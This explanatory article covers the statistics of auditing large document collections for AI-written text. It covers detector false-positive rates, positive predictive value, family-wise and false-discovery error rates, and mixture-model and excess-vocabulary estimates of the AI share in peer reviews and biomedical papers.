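# Statistical guarantees for auditing AI use across large document collections

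## Two questions an audit can ask, and the errors it can make

An audit for AI use systematically checks a document collection for text that a large language model (such as the one behind ChatGPT) wrote or substantially changed. Conferences audit peer reviews, publishers audit manuscripts, universities audit essays, and researchers audit anything from scientific abstracts to the open web. The collections range from a few hundred documents to millions. Auditors rarely see the documents being written, so they rely mostly on the finished text, which gives only statistical evidence about what produced it.

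An auditor can ask how much of a collection AI wrote, or which documents it wrote. The answer to the first question is the AI share, the true fraction of documents (or of sentences) that AI wrote or substantially changed. Statisticians call this the prevalence. The answer to the second is a list of documents, which usually also identifies their authors.

An audit can estimate the share of AI text in a collection without listing the documents that contain it. In *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024) estimated that language models had substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in peer reviews at four AI conferences, using a method that does not classify individual reviews. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran detectors on 5.1 million individual pages and reported that about 24% of crawlable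 web pages in August 2026 contained AI-generated or AI-edited text. They published this percentage rather than a list of flagged pages, so no page's owner had to answer for a detector's result.

An editor screening submissions needs a list of which ones used AI. Johnston (2026) reported in *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* that editors now use imperfect detectors for this, and that some writers say they have been falsely accused. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review days after the award, because a journalist had reported that a commercial detector flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI. Visokay and colleagues, who recount the case, think any one flag supports a much narrower claim than one about authorship.

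### From a text to a flag

A detector is a program that gives a text a score, usually higher the more the text resembles AI output. *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the methods into three families. Some compute a statistic directly, such as how often words typical of AI output appear, or how well a language model can predict each word from the words before it. Some are classifiers that developers train on large sets of labelled human and AI text. Others test for a watermark, a pattern that a model's provider built into its output. All three kinds then flag every text whose score exceeds a chosen threshold. The classifier described in OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) caught 26% of the AI-written texts in the company's own evaluation and wrongly flagged 9% of the human-written ones. OpenAI withdrew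 it for low accuracy in July 2023, less than six months after release.

The threshold is a choice, and it trades one error for another. As Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, put it, a higher threshold means greater conservatism: fewer false accusations, and more AI text that slips through. Better detectors improve the terms of the trade, but only up to a point. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, imagines an ideal detector that knows exactly how probable every possible text is under human authorship and under AI authorship, in a setting where the two are equally common. Its average error is still

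½ × (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if humans and AI produce the same texts at the same rates and 1 if no text could ever come from both. With a TV of 0.9, the best detector that anyone could build gets 5% of texts wrong. Zero error would require that every text an AI might produce be one that no human could have written, which for ordinary prose is hard to believe.

Commercial detectors often give labels without showing the threshold behind them. Some return "AI", "Human" or "Mixed", and someone has to decide whether "Mixed" counts as a flag. In its test of three detectors, Epoch AI, a research organisation, counted only a clean "AI" verdict as catching an AI passage. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) includes a check on essays that applicants submitted before ChatGPT existed, where every flag is presumably a mistake. GPTZero made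 very few mistakes when only its strict "AI" label counted as a flag, and about ten times as many when "Mixed" labels and lower-confidence verdicts also counted. A claim about a detector's false-positive rate is therefore incomplete without a definition of what counts as a flag.

### What a flag is worth

Statisticians treat each decision to flag a document as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that a human wrote the document, and the alternative is that AI did. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a score at least as high as the one the auditor saw. For example, if a document scores 0.93 and 1% of human-written documents score 0.93 or more, its p-value is 0.01. A small p-value is evidence against human authorship.

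Now let the auditor flag every document with a p-value of 0.01 or less. In the long run this rule flags 1% of human-written documents, and that fraction is its false-positive rate. Its power, or true-positive rate, is the fraction of AI-written documents that it flags. (Schnell and many others call power "sensitivity". The false-negative rate is whatever is left over, so 90% power means that the test misses 10% of AI documents.)

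Neither rate means much without the other. Emily Bender (2026), in *Pangram is not an oracle*, points out that a program can avoid all false positives by calling everything authentic, or all false negatives by calling everything synthetic. Accuracy, the fraction of all labels that are correct, is no better as a summary because it depends on the mix of documents in the test. In a collection with an AI share of 1%, a program that never flags anything is 99% accurate. Researchers therefore often fix one rate and report the other. *AEyeDE* (2026), for instance, reports its detector's power at a false-positive rate of exactly 1%, on the ground that false accusations are unacceptable in academic and forensic settings.

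Suppose an audit covers 10,000 documents, using a test with 90% power and a 1% false-positive rate. If the AI share is 10%, the test flags 900 of the 1,000 AI-written documents and 90 of the 9,000 human-written ones. The positive predictive value, which is the fraction of flagged documents that are AI-written, is then 900/990, or 91%.

In a collection of 10,000 documents with an AI share of 1%, the same test flags 90 of the 100 AI-written documents and 99 of the 9,900 human-written ones, so only 48% of the flags are right. The test's error rates are the same as before, but there is less AI text to find and slightly more human text to flag by mistake.

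| AI share | AI documents flagged | Human documents flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 50 | 99% |
| 10% | 900 | 90 | 91% |
| 1% | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 0% | 0 | 100 | 0% |

In any collection, a flag multiplies the odds that AI wrote the document by the power divided by the false-positive rate, which here is 90. At an AI share of 10%, the odds rise from 1:9 to 10:1. At an AI share of 1%, they rise from 1:99 to 90:99, a little worse than even. For the classifier that OpenAI withdrew, the multiplier was 26 divided by 9, just under 3, so about three in four flags would have been wrong in a collection with an AI share of 10%. In Schnell's example of a test with 95% power and a 5% false-positive rate, 16% of flags are right when the AI share is 1%, and 95% are right when it is 50%.

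People get this wrong all the time, including people who are being careful. VeryFinePrint (2026), in *Scanning for Pangram errors*, is the work of a moderator of a romance-book community who tested the commercial detector Pangram on more than two million words. The post cites a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 and explains it as the chance that a human wrote a text which Pangram has flagged. But the false-positive rate is the chance of a flag given a human author, and the moderator wants the chance of a human author given a flag. Suppose the detector's power is 99%. The two numbers then roughly agree if half the collection is AI-written. At an AI share of 1%, about one flag in 100 is wrong, and at 0.1% about one in 11. (A p-value invites the same slip. A p-value of 0.01 does not mean a 1% chance that the author is human.)

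The percentage a detector displays can also be confusing. Schnell notes that "98% AI-generated" might be a model score rescaled to look like a probability, an estimate of how many sentences seem AI-like, or a figure calibrated on some other population. Even in the most favourable case, where 98% is the probability of AI authorship in a collection that is half AI-written, the probability for the same essay falls to about 33% in a collection that is 1% AI-written.

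The example also shows that a test can estimate the AI share accurately and still misclassify many individual documents. At an AI share of 10%, the test flags 990 of 10,000 documents, or 9.9%. This estimate is nearly perfect only because the 100 AI documents it missed and the 90 human documents it wrongly flagged almost cancel out. The 90 people who wrote those human documents are still wrongly flagged. At an AI share of 1%, the estimate is also poor, since the test flags 1.9% of documents, nearly double the true share. An auditor who knows the two error rates can correct that percentage with a little algebra, but can't correct the list of flagged documents this way, because knowing that about 99 of the 189 flags are wrong doesn't help identify which 99.

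### When the 1% is not 1%

The discussion so far took the 1% false-positive rate as given. In practice, auditors measure the rate on one set of human texts and apply it to another, where the true rate can be very different. Visokay and colleagues set the threshold of an openly available Pangram model so that it wrongly flagged 1% of human text in a benchmark. They then ran it on web pages from before 2022. These pages are a negative control, a set of documents that auditors can assume are free of AI text, so every flag counts as a false positive. The model flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages and 28.5% of the pages that mixed English with another language. The false flags clustered within websites, which suggests that page templates triggered them rather than the prose.

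If the false positive rate in the example is 4.5% instead of 1%, the number of false flags at an AI share of 10% rises from 90 to 405, and the positive predictive value falls from 91% to 69%. At an AI share of 1%, the positive predictive value falls from 48% to 17%.

Other detectors do far better or far worse. Pangram 4, a commercial detector, flagged only 2 of 20,100 pages from the same control period. *Style as a Confound* (2026) reports false-positive rates on academic writing from 2018 to 2022 that ranged from 0.2% for one detector to 100% for another. The false-positive rate therefore depends on the detector, the threshold and the kind of text. One of the main points in dispute is whether an auditor can ever know it well enough for the documents at hand.

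### Many documents at once

Even if a test's false-positive rate is exactly 1%, the chance of at least one false flag grows with the number of human-written documents tested. For one document, the chance is 1%. For 100 documents tested independently, it is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. With the 9,000 human-written documents in the example, at least one false flag is almost certain.

That calculation depends on the errors being independent. Suppose instead that the 100 documents come from ten people with ten documents each, and that a person's style either always causes a false flag or never does. The chance of at least one false flag drops to about 10%, but the expected number is still one, because any person who is falsely flagged is flagged on all ten documents. In *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*, Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025) worry that an error rate that is low on average can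 still mean that a reviewer who happens to write like a language model is falsely accused every time.

A much better detector produces fewer false flags, but a large collection can still contain some. *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) gives the company's own detector a false-positive rate of 0.0041%. The Decoder (2026) reported this as one mistake per 24,000 documents, but the rate applies only to human-written documents. The company also reports that the detector misses about one AI-written document in 294. If the false-positive rate holds for the collection being audited and errors are independent, an auditor has a 31% chance of at least one false flag among 9,000 human-written documents and should expect about 41 among a million.

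An auditor who means to publish a list therefore needs an error rate for the whole list. There are two standard ones.

The family-wise error rate (FWER) is the probability that an audit wrongly flags at least one human-written document. Rao and colleagues use it as their standard for peer review. Holding the FWER at 5% across 9,000 human-written documents requires a false-positive rate of around 1 in 180,000 for each, and a threshold that strict may miss most of the AI text. Statisticians have correction procedures for setting such thresholds, but Rao and colleagues found the usual ones too conservative to be useful in their setting.

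The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected fraction of flagged documents that are human-written, with the fraction counted as zero when an audit flags nothing. Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed controlling it in 1995. In a large audit, the FDR is close to one minus the positive predictive value. In the example, it is about 9% at an AI share of 10% and about 52% at an AI share of 1%, while the FWER is almost 100% in both cases. The FDR is never larger than the FWER, and the two are equal when humans wrote every document, because every flag is then false.

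Which of them an auditor should choose depends on what happens to the people on the list. An audit with an FDR of 5% that flags 1,000 documents will, on average, flag about 50 that humans wrote. If a flag only means that an editor reads the manuscript again, 50 unnecessary readings may be acceptable. If a flag means a rejected paper or a misconduct charge, the audit will wrongly penalize about 50 people.

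### Four views of the evidence

Researchers disagree about what AI detection results can justify, and their positions fall into four groups. The first holds that auditors should measure populations and accuse no one, and a method like that of Liang and colleagues is useful even with that restriction. The second holds that a detector can support accusations if it has been calibrated on the right kind of human text and its false positives are capped, as Jabarian and Imas do with what they call policy caps. The third group, which includes Rao and colleagues, would trust only a signal planted by the auditor or the model's provider, because the false-positive rate then depends only on chance and not on how people write. The fourth holds that no score is sufficient evidence against an individual. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) concludes that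 universities should not use detector scores as standalone evidence of misconduct.

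## The case for measuring populations: estimating the AI share with a mixture model

AI models use some words far more often than people do. A single use of such a word is weak evidence of AI, since a person may simply like "meticulous", but a jump in its frequency across a whole collection is harder to explain by taste. In the reviews for ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference, Liang and colleagues found that "commendable" was 9.8 times as likely to occur in a sentence as before, "intricate" 11.2 times and "meticulous" 34.7 times. This change is visible across the almost 28,000 reviews without identifying which ones AI helped to write.

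Errors in a population estimate also don't lead to false accusations against individuals, as errors in judging single documents can. Liang (2026), in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, describes a test of seven widely used detectors in which more than half of the essays that non-native speakers had written for an English exam were classified as AI-generated. Because a population estimate doesn't identify anyone, it also protects the anonymity of reviewers. For many decisions, a percentage is enough. A conference doesn't need names to find out whether its ban on AI reviews works, or whether short deadlines push people towards ChatGPT.

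### One word in ten thousand sentences

Suppose that a word appears in 1% of human sentences and 10% of AI sentences, and that an auditor finds it in 2.8% of the sentences in a collection. If α is the AI share, the auditor should expect to find the word at a rate of

(1 − α) × 1% + α × 10%.

Setting this equal to 2.8% gives α = (2.8 − 1)/(10 − 1), or 20%.

As a detector, the same word would be hopeless. Among 10,000 sentences with an AI share of 20%, it appears in 200 of the 2,000 AI sentences and in 80 of the 8,000 human ones. Flagging every sentence that contains it would miss 90% of the AI text, and 29% of the flags would be wrong. The estimate of the share is nevertheless fairly precise. Its standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is

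√(0.028 × 0.972 / 10,000) / 0.09 ≈ 0.018,

or 1.8 percentage points. The 0.09 is the gap between the word's two rates, so a word that AI models and people use about equally often gives a very noisy estimate. The number of sentences sits under the square root, which means that halving the error takes four times as much text.

| Sentences in the collection | Standard error (points) | 95% interval for the AI share |
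|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.8 | 9% to 31% |
| 10,000 | 1.8 | 16% to 24% |
| 100,000 | 0.6 | 19% to 21% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.2 | 19.6% to 20.4% |

### From one word to a vocabulary

Liang and colleagues do the same thing with many words at once, starting from two sets of reference texts. For the human set, they took about 40,000 ICLR reviews from 2018 to 2022, all written before ChatGPT was released. For the AI set, they had GPT-4 write reviews of papers, using the version available when the reviewers they wanted to study were working.

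For each word t, they then calculated p(t), the fraction of human sentences that contain it, and q(t), the fraction of AI sentences that contain it. They used only adjectives, excluding technical terms, because adjectives gave steadier results than adverbs, verbs or nouns.

From these fractions they computed how probable each sentence x is under human authorship. This is the product of p(t) over the adjectives in the sentence, times the product of 1 − p(t) over all the adjectives that are not in it:

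P(x) = ∏ p(t) [t in x] × ∏ (1 − p(t)) [t not in x].

Q(x), the probability under AI authorship, is the same product with q in place of p. Multiplying treats words as independent, which they aren't, and the authors accept that this simplification adds some error.

The mixture model describes the collection as a blend in which each sentence comes from the distribution

(1 − α)P + αQ.

The log-likelihood of the whole collection, for a given α, adds up one term per sentence:

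L(α) = Σ log((1 − α)P(xᵢ) + αQ(xᵢ)).

By this stage P(xᵢ) and Q(xᵢ) are just numbers, and α is the only unknown. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the α that makes L(α) largest, in other words the share under which the observed sentences are least surprising. A sentence full of words that AI models favour pulls the estimate up. One with no telling adjective barely moves it. In the one-word case, with 280 sentences out of 10,000 containing the word, the formula becomes

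L(α) = 280 log(0.01 + 0.09α) + 9,720 log(0.99 − 0.09α),

which peaks at α = 0.2, the same answer as before.

The 95% interval for α comes from the bootstrap. Each run draws a new collection of the same size from the observed one, with replacement, so some text appears more than once and some not at all, and α is estimated again. This is repeated 30,000 times, and the middle 95% of the estimates form the interval. Reviews average about 26 sentences, so ICLR 2024 provides roughly 700,000 sentences, and the interval extends only 0.2 percentage points either side of the estimate.

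There is also a theorem about sample size. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate from n sentences differs from the true α by no more than

(1 / (κα(1 − α))) × √(2 log(2/δ) / n),

where κ is a lower limit on how much P and Q differ, in relative terms, on any one sentence. The useful part is the n under the square root, which gives the same rate of improvement as the table above. As a numerical guarantee the bound is very loose (in the one-word case, with 10,000 sentences, it allows an error of more than 100 percentage points). It also assumes that the sentences are independent draws and that P and Q are known exactly. Neither is true in practice. Twenty-six sentences by one reviewer share that reviewer's habits, so they carry less information than 26 sentences by different people. And P and Q are themselves estimates, a weakness that turns out to matter much more.

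### Tests with a known answer

To check the method, Liang and colleagues mixed human reviews from ICLR 2023, all written before ChatGPT's release, with AI reviews in known proportions from 0% to 25%. The estimate was 1.6% when the true share was 0%, 10.5% when it was 10%, and 23.3% when it was 25%. The error stayed below 1.8 percentage points. It reached 2.4 points on reviews from conferences that were not a source of reference texts.

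They compared this with classifying every sentence and counting those flagged as AI-written. The best classifier was a version of BERT, a small language model, that they had trained on the same reference texts. Its error reached 6.2 points on ICLR and 11.2 points elsewhere. Three ready-made detectors were useless for this because their counts hardly changed with the true share. One labelled about 99% of sentences as AI-written even when none were, and another labelled almost none, whatever the true share.

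The comparison is a little unfair to BERT because it uses raw counts. BERT's count on ICLR rose steadily from 1.1% to 18.8% as the true share increased, so an auditor who corrected it for the classifier's known error rates would have come much closer to the true share. But at NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, the count reached only 13.8% when the true share was 25%, and a correction learned on ICLR would still have left it about 7 points short. The mixture model lost far less accuracy when carried over from one conference to the other.

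Two further checks help clarify what α measures. When ChatGPT only proofread human reviews, the estimate for ICLR rose from 1.5% to 2.2%, and the changes at two other conferences were just as small, so spelling and grammar fixes can't account for a large estimate. In the second check, a model reduced real reviews to outlines and then expanded the outlines into full reviews. The method counted nearly all of this text as AI-written, estimating 22.7% on ICLR when the true share was 25%. A reviewer who forms every judgment alone and has ChatGPT turn the notes into paragraphs therefore adds about as much to α as one who has ChatGPT write the whole review without reading the paper. The authors say they do not believe many reviewers had ChatGPT write whole reviews.

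### What happened to peer review

| Reviews | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 1.6% (2023) | 10.6% (2024) |
| NeurIPS | 1.9% (2022) | 9.1% (2023) |
| CoRL (robotics) | 2.4% (2022) | 6.5% (2023) |
| EMNLP (language processing) | no data | 16.9% (2023) |
| Nature portfolio journals | 1.0% (2022) | 1.6% (2023) |

The middle column is a negative control. The true share there is zero or nearly zero, so those percentages show how far off the method is on each venue's own prose. At the three conferences with data from both periods, the later estimate is roughly three to seven times as large. The small rise at the Nature journals, for which Liang and colleagues fitted a separate model, is within the margin of error. EMNLP's estimate is the highest, but it is also the least well supported because there are no earlier reviews to check it against.

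The method can also be used to compare groups of reviews. At ICLR 2024, the estimated AI share was 11.3% for reviews submitted within three days of the deadline and 8.8% for earlier ones. It was 13.3% for reviewers who never replied to the paper's authors and 3.6% for those who replied four or more times. These are correlations, and overworked reviewers may both reply less and use ChatGPT more. Organisers can still act on such findings by moving a deadline or lightening a workload.

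### Papers, press releases and complaints

*Mapping the Increasing Use of LLMs in Scientific Papers* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), by the same group, analysed 950,965 papers. It estimated that by February 2024 AI had substantially modified 17.5% of the sentences in computer science abstracts and 4.9% of those in mathematics abstracts. The computer science estimate for November 2022 was 2.3%; ChatGPT was released on the last day of that month. The group made two changes to its method. It used the full vocabulary instead of adjectives, and it built the AI reference texts by having a model summarise a human paragraph as an outline and then write a new paragraph from that outline. Simply asking a model for an abstract on a topic would have produced invented results, and most scientists don't use these tools that way.

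*Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a larger version of the study, covers 1.12 million papers up to September 2024, when the estimate for computer science abstracts was about 23%. *Most Biomedical Publications Show Signs of LLM-Assisted Writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) surveys published estimates, and the latest mixture-model figures it lists are also from September 2024. Its own method, based on excess words, gives much higher numbers for biomedical papers. The share could have changed a lot in two years, so none of these percentages should be used as an estimate for today.

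*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to four kinds of public writing outside science. The estimated AI share of complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rose from a baseline of 1.5% to 17.7% by August 2024. The estimate was 23.8% for corporate press releases on the Newswire platform in September 2024, and 13.7% for United Nations press releases. Estimates for small firms' job postings mostly reached between 5% and 10% by October 2023, and were higher for young companies.

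In all four areas, growth was fast in 2023 and then slowed or stopped. The paper offers two explanations: most people inclined to use AI had started by then, or newer models' text had become harder to distinguish from human writing. A mixture model can't separate the two. If its AI reference texts come from an old model and people switch to one that writes differently, the estimate can level off while actual use keeps climbing. Repeating the press release analysis with reference texts from a newer model, GPT-4 as of August 2024, gave only slightly higher estimates, so this effect was probably small at that point.

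They suggest reading their figures as a lower bound because the method misses AI text that people have edited heavily. But when they tested the method on complaints with a known AI share, it overestimated the share at every level they tried. For example, it estimated 17.1% when the true share was 15%. Correcting for this error would lower the August 2024 estimate from 17.7% to about 16%. Whether the published figure is too low or too high depends on how much heavily edited text there was, which the tests do not measure.

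### How much depends on the reference texts

A bootstrap interval accounts for chance variation in which text ended up in the collection, but not for errors in P and Q, because the procedure holds them fixed. In the one-word case, suppose people ask AI for lighter edits than the auditor did when building the reference texts, so the word appears in 5% of their AI sentences instead of 10%. The observed rate of 2.8% now implies a share of (2.8 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 45%. If the word instead appears in 20% of their AI sentences, the share is under 10%. In both cases, an auditor with a million sentences would report a share of 20%, give or take 0.4 points.

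Differences in the AI reference texts may explain a well-known disagreement between two estimates. Geng and Trotta (2024), in *Is ChatGPT Transforming Academics' Writing Style?*, estimated that about 35% of computer science abstracts on arXiv, the preprint server, were in ChatGPT's style by January 2024. Liang and colleagues' study of papers estimated 17.5% for the same kind of abstracts one month later. Geng and Trotta built their AI reference texts by giving GPT-3.5 real abstracts with the instruction "revise the following sentences". A light revision keeps much of the original wording, so each revised abstract shifts the word counts only a little, and a large share of them is needed to account for the change in the real data. Writing a new paragraph from an outline, as in Liang and colleagues' study, should shift the counts more, so a smaller share would account for the same change.

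Holzwarth and colleagues likewise attribute the gap to the choice of prompts and models, but the methods also differed. Geng and Trotta fitted their model by least squares on selected words, and they counted abstracts where the other study counted sentences, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the prompt alone. Geng and Trotta note that their figure is relative to one simple prompt and that the estimate could exceed 100% if people use more precise prompts.

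The original study of peer reviews provides cleaner evidence. Liang and colleagues built the AI reference texts with GPT-3.5, then tested the method on sets of reviews in which GPT-4 had written 10%. The method estimated 14.7% on ICLR and 15.3% on NeurIPS. When GPT-3.5 had also written the AI reviews in the test set, the ICLR estimate was 12.1%. Only the model differed between the two tests, and both models came from the same company. Changing the prompt caused smaller errors, of up to 2.8 points on ICLR and 3.9 on CoRL.

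The human reference texts can also bias the estimate if they don't match how the group being measured writes. Wu and Yao (2026), in *AI evaluation may bias perceptions*, sorted journal abstracts from 2020 into 234 groups by country and field, and had a ChatGPT model rephrase a sample from each. They then estimated the AI share in papers from 2021, when the true share was effectively zero. With one pooled set of reference texts, the estimates averaged 4.4% but ranged widely, with 17% for economics and management, 9% for the United States, and at most about 1% for Russia. When each group had its own reference texts, the average stayed about the same, but the standard deviation across groups fell from 5.2 percentage points to 1.6.

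The false 17% in economics does not discredit the similar 17.5% estimate for computer science, because Liang and colleagues fitted a separate model for each field and got only 2.3% for computer science just before ChatGPT. Comparisons between countries are most at risk of error, since Wu and Yao found that about 80% of the variation in how strongly the typical AI words mark a text was between countries within the same field. They also found that, for papers from 2025, pooled reference texts gave higher estimates of AI use in the United States and Britain, and lower estimates in Russia, Brazil and Japan, than each group's own texts did.

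This gives some reason to worry about studies that borrow their word frequencies. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) applies frequencies from computer science abstracts to both papers and peer reviews, although reviewers and authors write quite differently. *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025) applies frequencies from biology preprints to published biomedical papers, which is a closer match, but the claim in its title compares countries. It is safer to build the reference texts from the collection under study. *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (2026) does this by having GPT-3.5 rewrite the same kind of grant abstracts it examines. The human reference texts then match the collection, but the AI texts may not, because researchers who use AI for grant proposals may use very different models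 or prompts.

An auditor can check P against old documents from the same venue, at least for the period before ChatGPT. Q can't be checked the same way, because hardly anyone has a large sample of real documents with a record of how their authors used AI. A rise from 1.6% to 10.6% at one conference is therefore good evidence that AI use went up a lot, but the 10.6% figure itself depends on the assumption that reviewers used AI in roughly the way it was used to produce the reference texts.

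### Shrinking the collection to one paper

An auditor can also apply the formula to a single document. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026) does so, treating each paper as a mixture of human and AI sentences and estimating the AI fraction for that paper. It defends the method as more robust than judging individual texts because the estimation works on a whole corpus, but that defence fails when the corpus is one paper. With 200 sentences, the standard error in the one-word case is 13 points. A full vocabulary would reduce that error, but however many words the model uses, P still describes the average human writer. In a large collection, one author's fondness for "notably" and another's dislike of it roughly cancel out, but in a single paper, the one author's habits can bias the estimate.

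The method can also be less accurate than an ordinary classifier at judging single texts. *Analysis of Potential Generative AI Use in Abstracts of KAKENHI-Funded Projects* (2026), a study of Japanese research grants, labeled a text AI-written when its estimated AI share passed 50%. This rule was right for 93.2% of the test texts, compared with 99.7% for a BERT classifier. Errors in single papers may not matter much to a researcher who averages thousands of these scores. But the researcher still has a score for each paper, and only their own decision stops them from publishing a list of suspects.

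## Estimating the AI share from excess words alone

An auditor can estimate the AI share without AI reference texts by comparing how often words appear now with how often they would have appeared if ChatGPT had never been released. Epidemiologists estimate excess deaths in a pandemic the same way, by projecting earlier death rates forward and subtracting the expected deaths from the actual deaths.

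In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to 15.1 million abstracts in PubMed, an index of biomedical papers. For each word, they took the fraction of abstracts that contained it in 2021 and 2022 and extended the trend in a straight line to 2024. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as the trend predicted. The share of abstracts containing "potential", a much more common word, was 5.2 percentage points above the trend.

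Vocabulary changes for other reasons too. In 2021, 190 words were far above trend, but almost all of them were about the pandemic, such as "remdesivir". In 2024 there were 454 such words, and 379 of them were style words, mostly verbs and adjectives, that could appear in a paper on any topic. *Lexical Diffusion*, a study of one ophthalmology journal, gives some independent evidence that such style words track AI use and not just fashion. Articles whose authors disclosed AI writing help had a higher density of AI-associated words in their discussion sections than other articles, but there was no detectable difference in ordinary academic words.

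### Two lower bounds

Let q be the fraction of documents that contain a marker word, p_human the fraction that would contain it if nobody used AI, and p_LLM the fraction of AI-assisted documents that contain it. If b is the fraction of documents written with some AI help, then

q = (1 − b) p_human + b p_LLM.

This is the one-word mixture formula again, except that it counts documents instead of sentences and p_LLM is now unknown. Rearranging gives

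b = (q − p_human) / (p_LLM − p_human).

The denominator can't be larger than 1, so b is at least q − p_human, the plain gap between the observed and expected frequencies. A tighter bound comes from noticing that p_LLM can't be larger than 1 either:

b ≥ (q − p_human) / (1 − p_human).

Holzwarth, Kobak and colleagues illustrate both bounds with the word "these". In December 2025 it appeared in 50% of the biomedical abstracts they studied, compared with 33% predicted from the pre-ChatGPT trend. The gap implies that at least 17% of abstracts had AI help. But about a third of the AI-assisted abstracts would have contained "these" anyway, so they add nothing to the gap. Allowing for them raises the bound to 0.17/0.67, or 25%.

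The true figure could be much higher. If only 60% of AI-assisted abstracts contain "these", then b is 0.17/0.27, or 63%.

### From a bound to an estimate

Holzwarth and colleagues pool marker words to get closer to the true figure. A document now counts if it contains at least one word from the pool, and the same two formulas apply. They start with the rarest of the 379 style words and then add more common ones.

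A pool of rare words misses a lot of AI text. The 200 rarest gave a bound of only 11% for December 2025, less than "these" gives on its own. If the pool is too large, almost every human document contains one of its words, so 1 − p_human is close to zero and the result is mostly noise. The paper therefore tries 19 cut-offs, discards any with a standard error above 2.5 percentage points, and takes the highest remaining bound as its estimate of b. Picking the highest of several noisy bounds tends to give one that is slightly too high, though the limit on the standard error keeps this small. Nearly all documents usually contained at least one word from the best pools. The paper infers that p_LLM was close to 1, which would make the bound close to the truth.

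On simulated collections of 100,000 texts, the procedure estimated the AI share to within 2 percentage points at every true level from 0% to 100%. The simulation used 500 marker words, each 1.5 to 6 times as common in AI text as in human text. It kept word frequencies in human writing the same before and after ChatGPT, so there was no trend to project. The test therefore supports the pooling step, but it can't show that a line fitted to 2018–2022 predicts how people would have written in 2025.

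### What it finds in biomedical papers

Holzwarth and colleagues applied the method to 1.19 million open-access papers from PubMed Central, a full-text archive. Authors are more likely to use AI somewhere in a longer section, and the AI text is more likely to include a marker word, so the researchers also estimated b for random 255-word extracts, about the length of an abstract.

| Part of the paper | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | December 2025 | December 2025, 255-word extracts |
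|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 9% | 31% | 53% | 68% | 67% |
| Introduction | 11% | 34% | 50% | 63% | 59% |
| Methods | 11% | 29% | 46% | 54% | 32% |
| Results | 11% | 30% | 47% | 58% | 46% |
| Discussion | 14% | 43% | 68% | 78% | 68% |
| Whole paper | 19% | 52% | 77% | 89% | 40% |

These numbers are far above earlier ones. Gray (2024), in *ChatGPT "contamination"*, used a few keywords to estimate that slightly over 1% of articles published in 2023 had AI help. For 2024, Kobak and colleagues put the figure at 13.5% or more of PubMed abstracts. They got 13.6% from a pool of 291 rare words and 13.4% from ten common ones, such as "crucial" and "notably", and took the average. (The "at least 10%" that people still quote comes from their preprint, *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary* (2024), which used data up to June 2024.)

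The 13.5% is consistent with the 31% for abstracts in the same year because it is an unadjusted gap between the share of abstracts containing certain words and the share expected without AI. Suppose half of all abstracts have AI help, and a pool of words appears in all of those and in 60% of the others. The gap is then 20 points, and dividing it by 1 − 0.6 recovers the 50%. The two studies also used different collections and baseline years, which could account for some of the difference.

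*An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (Lee, 2026) offers a cleaner comparison because it applies both methods to the same Korean abstracts. The plain gap for a pool of words was 20.6% in 2025 and 33.0% in 2026, while Holzwarth and colleagues' estimator gave 41.9% and 72.1%.

### Countries, and a one-point error

| First author's country | Papers with a marker word, 2022 | Papers with a marker word, 2025 | Estimated b, 2025 |
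|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 72% | 96% | 85% |
| China | 75% | 97% | 82% |
| Taiwan | 77% | 96% | 80% |
| Germany | 90% | 96% | 53% |
| United States | 93% | 97% | 39% |
| United Kingdom | 91% | 95% | 28% |

The estimate was 37% across all the mainly English-speaking countries and 72% for the rest of the world. Some of this gap is surely real, since many researchers use AI to translate or correct their English. But Kobak and colleagues point out that native speakers may be better at noticing unnatural words in AI output and deleting them, in which case the method would miss their AI use.

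The low estimates are also much more fragile than the high ones. The bound can be written as

1 − (1 − q) / (1 − p_human),

which depends only on the documents that contain no marker word. In Britain, 5% of papers had none in 2025, and the published estimate implies that the trend predicted about 7%. If the trend is wrong by one point and the right prediction is 6%, the British estimate drops from 28% to about 16%. The same one-point error moves the South Korean estimate from 85% to 84%, because there the trend predicted that about 27% of papers would have no marker word and only 4% had none.

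The estimate also depends on the choice of word pool. To compare countries, Holzwarth and colleagues used one fixed pool of 251 words, slightly smaller than the best pool for whole papers. With that pool, the worldwide estimate for 2025 falls from 77% to 68%.

### Would human writing have stayed on trend?

Lee tested the projection on a negative control, using many combinations of baseline and target years from 2017 to 2022. The pooled gap never exceeded 2.9 points, even when the projection extended four years ahead from only two years of data. Ordinary drift in Korean academic style is therefore much too small to explain a gap of 33 points.

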